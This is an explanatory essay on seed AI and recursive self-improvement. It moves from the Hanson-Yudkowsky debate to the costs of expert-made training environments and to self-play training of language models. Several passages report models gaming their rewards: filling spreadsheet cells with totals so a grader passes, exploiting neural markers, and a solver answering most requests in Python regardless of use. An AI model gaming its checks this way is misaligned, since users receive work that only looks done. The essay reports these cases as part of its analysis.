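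$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \quad \text{if } k < 1$$

When $k$ is 0.5, the AI doubles the value of its programmers' work. When $k$ is 0.9, it multiplies that value by ten, but it still stops improving whenever they stop working. At 1 or above, it can keep improving without them. An AI could therefore be a useful assistant for years without being close to an explosion, and a small rise in $k$ near 1 would make a large difference. Yudkowsky compared this to dominoes, where the effect of the first one depends on how the others are arranged. He admitted that nobody knew where the threshold was.

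LessWrong's wiki entry on seed AI mentions a stricter, theoretical design, the Gödel machine, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The machine runs a program while also searching for proofs. It rewrites any part of its code, including the search itself, when it finds a proof that the change would earn more reward than carrying on as before. Every rewrite is guaranteed to be an improvement under the machine's own assumptions, but the search is not guaranteed to find one in a practical amount of time. Proofs about the future behaviour of complicated programs are very hard to find, which is one reason people who improve AI systems test their changes instead.

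### What a baby starts with

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about how much a seed would need to contain. In his post "Shared AI Wins", Hanson dismissed the idea of feeding raw data into the right architecture. Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether a human baby gets raw data, data its parents have preprocessed, or standardised data.

Hanson answered that babies get raw data but bring to it a good architecture and the inherited expectations that he counted as content. Parents then direct children's attention to useful patterns, "and of course we just tell them lots of stuff too." Yudkowsky wanted to start an AI with less than that. Evolution supplied the expectations for humans, but for an AI, programmers would do some of that work and the AI would do the rest as it developed. He named Bayes' rule, causal graphs and modus ponens (the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B") as things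 the programmers could not leave out.

Hanson replied that babies manage without Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky explained that he did not mean a written formula, and that a learner can follow the rule without being able to state it. For example, suppose a baby hears footsteps before nine in ten of its feeds, and at one in ten of other moments. If a feed is coming at one moment in ten, footsteps should raise the baby's expectation to

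$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

A baby that gets more excited at the sound is doing something like this calculation. Hanson granted that babies follow some implications of the rule but said they clearly miss many others.

Hanson was happy to put such rules into an AI if it could be done cleanly, but he thought they would not get it very far and that it would still have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". The two men were therefore closer on the starting state than their rhetoric suggests, and further apart on what would happen next. Yudkowsky expected a good learner to work out most of what it needed, while Hanson expected it to need what earlier generations had worked out. In the live debate of 2011, Hanson said that ordinary people would outcompete a group of people with better brains who had been left alone in a forest, because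 ordinary people have a civilisation to draw on.

Language models start with less built-in knowledge than either Yudkowsky or Hanson had in mind. Nobody writes modus ponens into them, and their weights begin as random numbers. They then acquire an enormous amount of human knowledge by training on text. Yudkowsky was therefore right that an AI could start with little built in, and Hanson was right that it would inherit much of what it knows from humans.

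### Engelbart's tools and the strength of the loop

Hanson's favourite test case for self-improvement was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson argued in his volume with Yudkowsky that if tools that improve tools could ever make a small group get far ahead of others, this group should have done it. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

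Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. The tools helped people write and share documents but did not change the brains they thought with. If three-quarters of a designer's day is thinking, then software that eliminates all the other work makes the designer only a third faster, and the next version of the software cannot add to that gain. He saw the same limit in human culture. Culture grows quickly because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains that do the work stay the same, whereas a seed AI would improve the intelligence that makes the improvements.

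In one of his examples, researchers exist as software and run on the computers they design. Suppose they need two years to double the speed of their chips. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Yudkowsky expected growth to follow this pattern for as long as chips could otherwise have kept improving at a steady pace, but he did not expect the speed to become infinite. Hanson objected that such results are easy to get by choosing two things that speed each other up and ignoring diminishing returns. In real economies dozens of factors interact, and their combined effect is nearly always ordinary exponential growth.

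Both views fit one formula. Say that each insight doubles a system's ability, but that the next insight takes $g$ times as much work to find. The time for step $n$ is then

$$t_n = t_1 \left(\frac{g}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

Yudkowsky's software researchers have $g = 1$. With $g = 2$, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the first step takes a year, the first twenty steps take just under four years when $g = 1.5$, but the twentieth step alone takes more than 2,200 years when $g = 3$. The argument therefore depends on the value of $g$, which neither man could measure in 2008.

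### Twenty doublings

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson reduced the dispute to how powerful architecture is, and how many architectural insights a project could find how quickly. Imagine twenty deep insights, he wrote, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and gives the project just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they give

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

or about a millionfold. Hanson thought this "nowhere near enough". He did not explain why, but the scenario he was attacking has one AI growing within weeks from something nobody notices into something stronger than the rest of the world. If the project begins with the equivalent of a million dollars a year, a millionfold gain brings it to a trillion, and the world economy produces more than a hundred times that.

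On those figures, though, seven more doublings would be enough, so Hanson's point that the insights have to come one after another without a gap is stronger than his point about the size of the total. He had looked for such a series in AI research and found "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts", in systems that had too little content. He also asked whether such a series had ever occurred in evolution.

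When Yudkowsky argued from evolution, he usually cited the chimpanzee. Its brain has a quarter of the volume of a human brain, but four chimpanzees together cannot do what one person can. Hanson instead thinks that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, and that intelligence consists mainly of many tools that are not fully general, according to AI Impacts' summary of his views. Yudkowsky's argument also required larger improvements than Hanson's. In 2011 he guessed that about ten insights, or possibly just one or two, might separate existing programs from superhuman ones. For ten insights to give a millionfold gain, each would have to multiply ability by four.

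Later progress supports the idea of a dense series of improvements more than Hanson expected, but offers less support for the idea that a lone project could find them. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given level about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, twenty halvings take a little over thirteen years. But most of these improvements were small, and they were found by thousands of people in competing organisations, who had rapidly growing amounts of computing to experiment with.

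### How large a seed has to be

If a seed could be a few pages of code, one clever group might write it. If it needed gigabytes of carefully chosen material, it would take an industry. The human genome is the usual yardstick, because it is enough to start a brain growing. It has about three billion letters, each one of four, so each letter takes two bits:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ megabytes}$$

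This is an upper bound on the inherited part of a mind, and probably a very loose one. The genome also contains the instructions for the liver and the immune system, and much of it has no known function. Less than 2% of it, about 15 megabytes, codes for proteins, although other stretches matter because they control when genes switch on.

The genome is also far too small to list the brain's connections, which Yudkowsky put at a hundred trillion. Even at one bit per connection, the list would be about 17,000 times longer than the genome. DNA must therefore supply general rules for growing and adjusting connections, while development and experience supply the details.

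| | Size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Code of nanoGPT, a small program for training language models | about 30 kilobytes | 240,000 |
| Weights of AlphaZero's chess network | about 90 megabytes | 700 million |
| Weights of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model | about 500 megabytes | 4 billion |
| Human genome | 750 megabytes | 6 billion |
| Weights of the largest Llama 3.1 | about 810 gigabytes | 6.5 trillion |

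The programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote nanoGPT in about 600 lines, and it can reproduce the smallest GPT-2. Its code is 25,000 times smaller than the human genome. The comparison leaves out the large library of standard routines that nanoGPT uses and the roughly nine billion tokens of text it needs for training. But a genome also needs things outside itself, including a working cell, a mother and, later, other people to talk to. nanoGPT is not a seed AI, since it cannot redesign anything, but it does show that a program can learn grammar and a fair amount of general knowledge without anyone writing them in.

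The number of weights in a network is a poor measure of how much work programmers put into it. A programmer can turn a ten-layer network into a hundred-layer one by adding a zero to a line of code, which multiplies both the number of weights in those layers and the computing bill by ten. Many weights are also redundant, and engineers can often shrink a trained network to a tenth of its size with little loss.

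The length of the code is also misleading in the other direction, because a very short seed could still be the product of decades of research. Dividing a network's starting weights by the right number takes a few characters of code, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody thought of it for sixty years. For the dispute over hand-encoding, the most useful measure would be the hours people spend on material that serves only one domain. The $d$ terms count these hours, which can't be determined from file size.

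### Where a self-taught player's knowledge comes from

AlphaZero's weights hold 700 million bits, but the program started with only the rules of chess and a training method, both of which are short. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two standard theories of information do not adequately explain where the rest came from.

Claude Shannon's theory measures information by surprise. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a certain event carries none. Following fixed rules produces no surprises, so it cannot add information. Andrey Kolmogorov's theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program containing the rules of chess, AlphaZero's training method and the starting value for its random numbers could print the finished weights if run long enough. So by this measure too, the weights contain hardly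 more information than the rules. Yet the weights enable a player to beat a grandmaster, which the rules alone do not.

Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would have no use for the weights, because it could work out perfect chess from the rules. Real observers can't do this, so Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Formally, the observer looks for the shortest total description of the data, which consists of a model that runs within a time limit and whatever the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of that model, and the rest of the description is what looks random to the observer.

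We can roughly estimate how much structure a network learns from data by tracking its error during training. If the data are one line of code repeated a million times, the error drops almost at once because there is little to learn. If they are random passwords, it never drops. With ordinary prose, the error keeps falling for a long time as the network learns more regularities. The estimate is the area between the error curve and its final level. For example, if the error averages half a bit per token above its final level during the first ten million tokens, then stays at that level, the network has absorbed about five million bits of structure.

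On this account, computation can create information that is new to anyone who could not have done the computation. This supports the case for a seed AI against critics who sometimes say that a program cannot produce more than its authors put in. But it only helps when the answers follow from what the machine already has. A program can find good chess moves by thinking and playing because the rules determine which moves are good. No amount of computing would let a short program work out which drugs cause rashes or what a French tax inspector will accept, so a seed would have to get those facts from people's records or from the world. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, not whether that structure will be useful for a particular task.

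### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a reader went through the roughly 700-page Hanson and Yudkowsky volume and scored the predictions that events had tested by then, by asking which man's followers would have been more surprised. Each prediction in the table is Yudkowsky's, and Hanson took the other side.

| Yudkowsky's prediction | Verdict in 2023 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc will not work | Yudkowsky | The best systems use nothing from it |
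| AI will arrive before emulated brains | Yudkowsky, by a little | AI is well on its way and emulation isn't, but both men had been very unsure |
| AI systems will find it hard to share what they have learned | Hanson | Designs converged, and people routinely reuse trained networks |
| Improvements to one system will not carry over to others | Hanson | A better transformer helps with speech, images and text alike |
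| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress since 2012 has depended on huge increases in computing |
| An AI can do without most human content | Unclear | Go programs suggest yes, language models no |
| A few insights will be enough | Unclear | It depends on what counts as an insight |

The reviewer judged that Hanson had done a little better overall, though other weightings could make it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. The judgment on computing power hurt Yudkowsky most, because he had estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as clever as a person. Some readers thought this judgment was too harsh. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the later papers on transformers than from the later chips. That might be true, but with the papers alone they could not have trained anything like the models of 2023.

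The commenters disagreed most sharply about content. Yudkowsky had claimed in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero vindicated him, because it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got better. Hanson called this very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. The reviewer left the question open. One commenter would have sided with Hanson outright, because the systems people were excited about relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly did not produce new knowledge. That description fitted 2023 better than 2026. Another commenter pointed out that Hanson had admired Cyc because he expected builders to engineer many separate skills, so the success of one simple network trained on text should count against him.

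They also disagreed about whether AI systems share what they learn. Yudkowsky had predicted that if two AIs each formed their own concept of an apple, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". The reviewer noted that people can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Commenters replied that this generally works only if both networks began as copies of the same one, and that companies mostly train each new model afresh and discard the old one. Yudkowsky has the better case on weights, but human language turned out to be the common format he thought AI systems would lack. A model can learn from text that another model writes, and developers were already using GPT-4's output to train smaller models.

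All seven predictions concern the conditions for a runaway seed. None tests whether a system can keep redesigning itself once people stop helping, and in 2023 nobody had a system worth testing for this. By July 2026, companies were raising hundreds of millions of dollars to build one, Schlak reported for *Der Spiegel* (*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, 2026).

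## How much of today's models' skill people still supply

Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to teach language models and grade their work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These paid hours belong in the $d$ terms of the sum of human work, because they go into making a model good at a single field. They aren't hand-encoding in the strict sense, since nobody turns the lawyers' answers into rules. If every field needs such hours, people are still supplying knowledge field by field, now as training data rather than rules. That work is disappearing if training in some fields teaches a model most of what it needs in the others.

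### From text to marking schemes

People supply something at every stage of training, but they make only some of it for the machine.

| Stage | What people supply | Made for the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Books, web pages and code | No, though developers choose and filter it |
| Training on examples | Demonstrations, such as ideal answers or recordings of someone doing a job on a computer | Mostly yes |
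| Training on preferences | Ratings of the model's answers | Mostly yes |
| Reinforcement learning on work that needs judgement | Marking schemes that list what a good answer contains | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on work a program can check | Training environments, problems and verifiers | Yes, though some come from existing software projects |

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who produce training data for AI, describes a project at Mercor, a company that hires professionals for this work. Several hundred contractors wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each question took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. AI companies pay for these lists because most work has no clear test of success like checkmate in chess.

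A marking scheme is the item in the table most like a rule in an expert system. A tax accountant might give credit for asking whether the client also drives the company car at weekends. In an expert system, that rule would stay in the program and apply to every client with a car. In training, a second model uses it to score attempts at one question, and those scores are used to adjust the weights. The finished model doesn't use the marking scheme, so it must have learned any general habit of asking about private use during training.

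The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls this work "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era" in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). The comparison is fair in that companies are again paying experts to supply their knowledge. But the hard part for experts in the 1980s was finding the general rules behind their own judgement, whereas today's experts mostly have to judge individual cases, as they already do at work.

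### How a spreadsheet exercise becomes a training environment

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a guide to training environments, which Epoch AI published in early 2026. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which the model has to show revenue by region in a pivot table, a summary that groups and totals the rows of a longer list.

Engineers first build a working imitation of the spreadsheet program. It determines what the model can do, such as clicking a cell or typing a formula, and it must reset to the same starting state for every attempt. Someone who knows office work then writes a problem with a file of raw sales figures, an instruction and a correct table. The engineers then add a grader, which is code that compares the model's table with the correct one. A single imitation can support hundreds of problems.

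The grader is hard to get right because models find ways to score well without doing the job, which engineers call reward hacking. For example, a model might add up the sales some other way and type the totals into the cells. The numbers would match, but the user would not have a working pivot table. A better grader would change one sale in the raw data, refresh the table and check whether the total changed. The people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it took "many many iterations".

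The problem also has to be the right difficulty. In a common training method, the model attempts each problem many times, and the procedure strengthens whatever the better attempts did. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare. Suppose the model succeeds 2% of the time and makes 64 attempts. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 0.73$$

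Several interviewees wanted problems that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a problem once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Problems therefore become too easy as the model improves, and someone has to produce harder ones.

### What the material costs

Most people who gave Barber and Denain a price said a single problem costs between $200 and $2,000. A few complex software problems cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. According to Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which it can reuse for later models. Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments in a year.

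Spending on experts has grown quickly too. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, Weinberg and Hornstein reported in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), so they earned about $400 million from it in those six months. In China, 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) found prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in an application. A complete recording of a piece of office work could sell for about 10,000 yuan.

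Some sellers think these prices are too low. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, supposed that a model would soon write 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens, and make 64 attempts at each problem:

$$0.5 \times 15 \times 64 = 480 \text{ dollars}$$

If a developer reuses the problem in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on computing, and it would be foolish to spend that on a $100 problem. They expected developers to be paying a few thousand dollars per problem within about a year. The three run a company that makes environments, so they stand to gain from higher prices, and the usual prices in early 2026 were still below their forecast. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimated the computing for a hard software problem at only $10 to $1,000, apparently for a single run. But Redwood, an AI safety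 organisation that doesn't sell environments, also thought it reasonable for a developer to spend about as much on a problem as on the computing used to train on it.

Paying for data does not guarantee its quality. 虎嗅网 reports that developers have begun to test whether the data they buy improves their models, and have blacklisted suppliers of messy data. Even well-known problem sets can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming skill, after an audit of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

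### Better data or better algorithms

Millidge thinks that this kind of material explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. When extra computing can't explain an improvement, forecasters usually credit better algorithms. But Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and performs vastly better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to training data, which is now more plentiful and much closer to the skills developers care about. He admits that he is relying mostly on experience in the field, and suggests training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same computing, to see which change matters more.

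Experimenters have since run a small version of this test. They took one published model design and one collection of web text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on every pairing of design and text. At the largest scale they tried, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing, while switching from the oldest design to the newest helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The models were tiny by current standards, and small models probably benefit more from clean data because they have less capacity to spare for useless text.

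MIT FutureTech researchers found instead that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining came from a few design changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computing. Epoch AI describes one of their comparisons, in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. Small experiments will therefore tend to understate the benefit of a new design. But the researchers measured how well models predict text, which may not reflect much of the benefit of better data. Epoch AI thinks both better data and these design changes are important, but is not convinced that either can account for the full speed of progress.

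Even if Millidge is right, "data" covers two different kinds of work. Most of the seven text collections were selected from the same web crawl, so much of the 12-fold gain came from better ways of filtering it. The same filter can be applied to text about medicine, law and cookery, so the work of writing it belongs in $A$. Only material that experts make for one field adds to $d$. Most of that material is added after pretraining, a stage neither study examined.

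Developers keep buying this later material, which is the best evidence that it matters. Redwood Research argued that having enough good environments would not produce the sudden jump in ability that some people expected. Developers had been improving their environments all along, so the existing rate of progress already included the benefit. If so, developers have to keep buying expert-made material to maintain their current pace.

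### Whether training carries over

How long they must go on buying depends on transfer, the improvement that training in one domain produces in another. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason to expect little of it in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model gets something to learn from at every token. Ord puts this at no more than 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits later on, when the model can already guess most of what comes next. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, the model may write 10,000 tokens before finding out whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability $p$, that news carries

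$$I(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, and is only 0.14 bits at a 2% success rate. So the model gets at most 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, a 30,000th of what pretraining provides. On tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is a hundred times wider.

Since reinforcement learning has obviously worked, Ord guesses that it sacrifices breadth, so a model can become extremely good at what it practises without improving much elsewhere. DeepMind had hoped its Atari programs would carry skills from one game to another, but training on one game usually made the next harder to learn.

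The arithmetic shows a limit on how much a model can learn from each attempt, but we can infer little from it about how widely the lesson applies. Ord acknowledges that some bits are worth far more than others. The exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth almost nothing, whereas a habit of checking one's work could help in every profession and take very few bits to reinforce. The game-playing programs are also a poor guide, because they started with no knowledge that carried over from one game to the next, while a language model already has some knowledge of nearly every subject. In reply to a related argument of Ord's, Epoch AI said that there is little public data on scaling up reinforcement learning, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since the first reasoning models.

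Direct reports are mixed on how well training in one skill improves others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems are easy to produce but carry over less well to other abilities. A commenter on Millidge's essay pointed out that Anthropic's Claude had been getting better at the video game Pokémon, apparently without training on it. Epoch AI also sees models generalising "to some extent", but could not say how far. Developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model's skill at a task came from other training or from practice on that task.

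Larger models will not solve this by themselves, as Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). In the scaling law given earlier, a model's avoidable error is the sum of one part due to its limited size and another due to its limited data. Suppose both exponents are a third, and the developer has divided its computing in the best way, which makes the two parts equal. An infinitely large model would have no error of the first kind, so it could afford twice as much of the second. Because of the exponent, that means it could manage with

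$$\frac{1}{2^3} = \frac{1}{8}$$

of the data. Patel, using the published constants, also gets a saving of about tenfold, and he thinks people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than models do. The formula describes pretraining, so it may not hold for expert problems. But Patel notes that even after pretraining, each new skill takes the work of hundreds of experts, while an educated person can learn a programming language without a hundred professors.

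### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Patel argued that all this spending is a reason not to expect general AI soon. People learn on the job, so they don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. If models will soon be able to learn this way, he argued, it is pointless to build skills into them beforehand, and if they won't, general AI is not imminent.

The first half leaves out the money to be made in the meantime. Suppose a developer spends $10 million teaching its model a popular accounting program and earns an extra $1 million a month from it. The purchase pays off if a model that could have learned the program by itself is more than ten months away. A developer could therefore expect such a model within two years and still buy training environments today. Teaching a common skill once is also cheaper than having every copy of the model work it out for every customer.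 Patel accepted that reply for tools like web browsers. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* he went further, writing that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training because they spread the cost over billions of uses.

The second half is stronger. Patel's example is a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because someone would have to train the model on how one particular laboratory prepares its slides, and then train it again for each new small task, whereas a human assistant just picks these things up.

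Whether that rules out general AI depends on what the term means. Patel meant a system that could automate, say, 95% of office and professional jobs. The commenter who mentioned Pokémon imagined developers getting most of the way there without any breakthrough in learning. They would find a valuable skill that their models lack, buy material to teach it, include it in the next model, and repeat the process until most jobs were automated, perhaps within a decade. This is Cyc's programme with a much bigger budget and a better learner. It could work for jobs that consist mainly of common tasks, but it offers no good way to handle tasks like the one involving the laboratory's slides.

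Another reply is that developers need to buy only the skills of an AI researcher, because automated researchers could then invent the missing method of learning. Patel found this "super implausible", since the automated researchers would lack a child's ability to learn and would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also noticed that developers were paying for skills that no AI researcher needs, such as making PowerPoint slides, and inferred that they did not really expect to automate research soon.

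The inference from PowerPoint is weak because developers also need revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's application to sell shares, describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan. Anthropic has also committed to about $800 billion of computing, so it has a strong reason to sell slide-making while it works on automating research.

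Patel's other objection is stronger, but inventors can build machines with abilities they lack themselves. The people who designed calculators could not multiply ten-digit numbers instantly. AI research also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a training run ends with a score. But a new way of learning might take months to show that it works, and a model that got one pass or fail from each such project would learn very slowly. So bought skills could automate research before models can learn on the job, and that possibility is enough to answer the dilemma. This doesn't mean it will happen, though Patel himself had shortened his forecast by November 2026.

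### A price for the whole economy

Millidge thought that reaching general AI by having experts cover every skill would probably be "inordinately expensive", which is the old objection to hand-encoding. The estimate below of what it would cost uses present prices and the following assumptions, several of which are guesses.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task types | 20,000 | Roughly the size of O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation does |
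| Problems per task type | 500 | A guess. At this rate, the 24,667 coding problems that, according to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used for one model would cover about 50 task types |
| Price per problem | $1,000 | Near the middle of the range Barber and Denain report |
| Environments | 1,000 at $300,000 each | A guess that 20 task types can share one, at the top price for a copy of a complex product |
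| Computing per problem | $2,400 | The estimate by Erdil and colleagues |

Without transfer, the cost of the problems alone is

$$20{,}000 \times 500 \times \$1{,}000 = \$10 \text{ billion}$$

For transfer, assume that each time the number of task types already covered doubles, the next one needs 20% fewer problems. This is another guess, modelled on the way factories cut costs as they gain experience. The $n$th task type then needs

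$$500 \times n^{-0.32}$$

problems. The first needs 500 and the last about 20, and the total drops from 10 million to about 608,000.

| | Without transfer | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the problems | $10 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Building the environments | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Computing | $24 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $34 billion | $2.4 billion |

The problems alone would cost fifty times as much as Cyc did. But OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), so even the total without transfer is less than two years of one company's research budget. It is about 4% of Anthropic's computing commitments. If two-thirds of the $10 billion went to experts at an assumed $100 an hour, it would buy 67 million hours, or about 33,000 person-years.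 Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. If they all worked full time, they could supply those hours in little more than a year.

On these assumptions, encoding the common tasks of the economy is expensive but not prohibitively so, even without transfer. The estimate depends most on the guess about the number of problems. With 5,000 per task type instead of 500, writing them would cost $100 billion without transfer and about $6 billion with it. At $20,000 per problem, a price that might become normal if the work has to resemble a month-long project, the original 10 million problems would cost $200 billion. In those cases, transfer could decide whether anyone attempts the job. More money would speed up the work only to a point, since several people Barber and Denain interviewed said that the bottleneck was managing the experts and checking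 their work.

The estimate also leaves out whatever no national database lists, such as how one laboratory prepares its slides or which of a firm's clients pay late. If each of a million firms needed only 100 problems of its own, at the same price, that would add $100 billion, and some of the material would soon be out of date. The objection to hand-encoding still applies to this kind of knowledge, unless models can learn on the job.

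An experiment on transfer could settle most of this. A developer could choose 50 fields, set ten aside, and train copies of the same model on 5, 10, 20 and 40 of the others. Every copy would get the same total practice, so only the breadth would differ. The developer would then count how many expert-made problems each copy needed to reach a professional standard in the ten new fields, with specialists judging the results on real work. If the copy trained on 40 fields needed as many as the copy trained on five, people would still have to pay for each field separately. Under the 20% assumption, it would need about half as many, because going from 5 to 40 takes three doublings and $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. If it needed almost none, the $d$ terms for common work would be close to zero. Running the same test on tasks peculiar to individual firms would show whether the $d$ terms for those tasks were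 close to zero too.

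## Whether AI systems can produce their own training

Developers could stop buying practice problems if a model could write its own and grade its answers. AlphaZero did both for chess through self-play. Since 2025, several teams have tried the same with language models. The method works for a while, mostly where a program can check the answers.

### From human questions to none

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, began with half of the loop. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which started from the company's pretrained model and had no worked solutions to copy. People supplied questions with known answers. The model made 16 attempts at each, and a simple program compared the final answers with the right one or ran the model's code on test cases. Training then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

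$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and each get a reward of 1, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the right ones more likely.

R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to mark the answers, because it had seen models learn to exploit such markers in long training runs.

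In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write the questions as well. Acting as proposer, it might write a Python program that reverses a list and doubles every number, and choose the input 1, 2, 3. The computer runs the program and gets 6, 4, 2. The same model, acting as solver, gets the program and the input and has to work out the output. Other tasks hide the input or the program instead. The proposer doesn't need to provide the answer, because running the program produces it.

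The proposer's reward depends on $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

A question that the solver answers correctly one time in ten receives a reward of 0.9, while impossible and trivial questions receive none. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. With this training, a coding model with 7 billion weights improved its average on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points better than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, three times as much as its coding score, though the model had practised only on code.

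### Replacing the checker

Running Python code can't show whether an answer about contract law is right. R-Zero, another system from 2025, uses a vote to judge answers instead. A challenger writes a question, a solver answers it several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The challenger gets the highest reward when about half the answers match the most common one. In tests by Yu, Liang and colleagues (*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, 2025), R-Zero raised an 8-billion-weight model's average score over nine tests from 49.9 to 53.7.

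Voting makes a model more consistent, which is only useful if the model is usually right. Suppose a solver gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. The majority of nine answers is right 73% of the time. If the solver is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, and training on it mostly reinforces the mistake. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) warns that models training on their own judgement can settle on confidently wrong answers that they cannot detect.

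*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the loop on everyday requests, which have no single right answer. One model wrote the requests and answered them, and a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, scored the answers. The model got a higher reward for writing a request when its answers to that request scored badly. After training, it beat its original version in 40.6% of comparisons. Ties were counted separately, so an even match would give about a third. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of requests reached 40.9%.

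However, the requests became odd. After 500 rounds the model was generating questions about Montessori classrooms, and after 1,000 it produced a request for instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one scuba tank of air. With a different reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful. Kuba and colleagues added a second score, for which a copy of the original model rated the quality of each exchange, and found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But that copy has no knowledge that the model lacked at the start.

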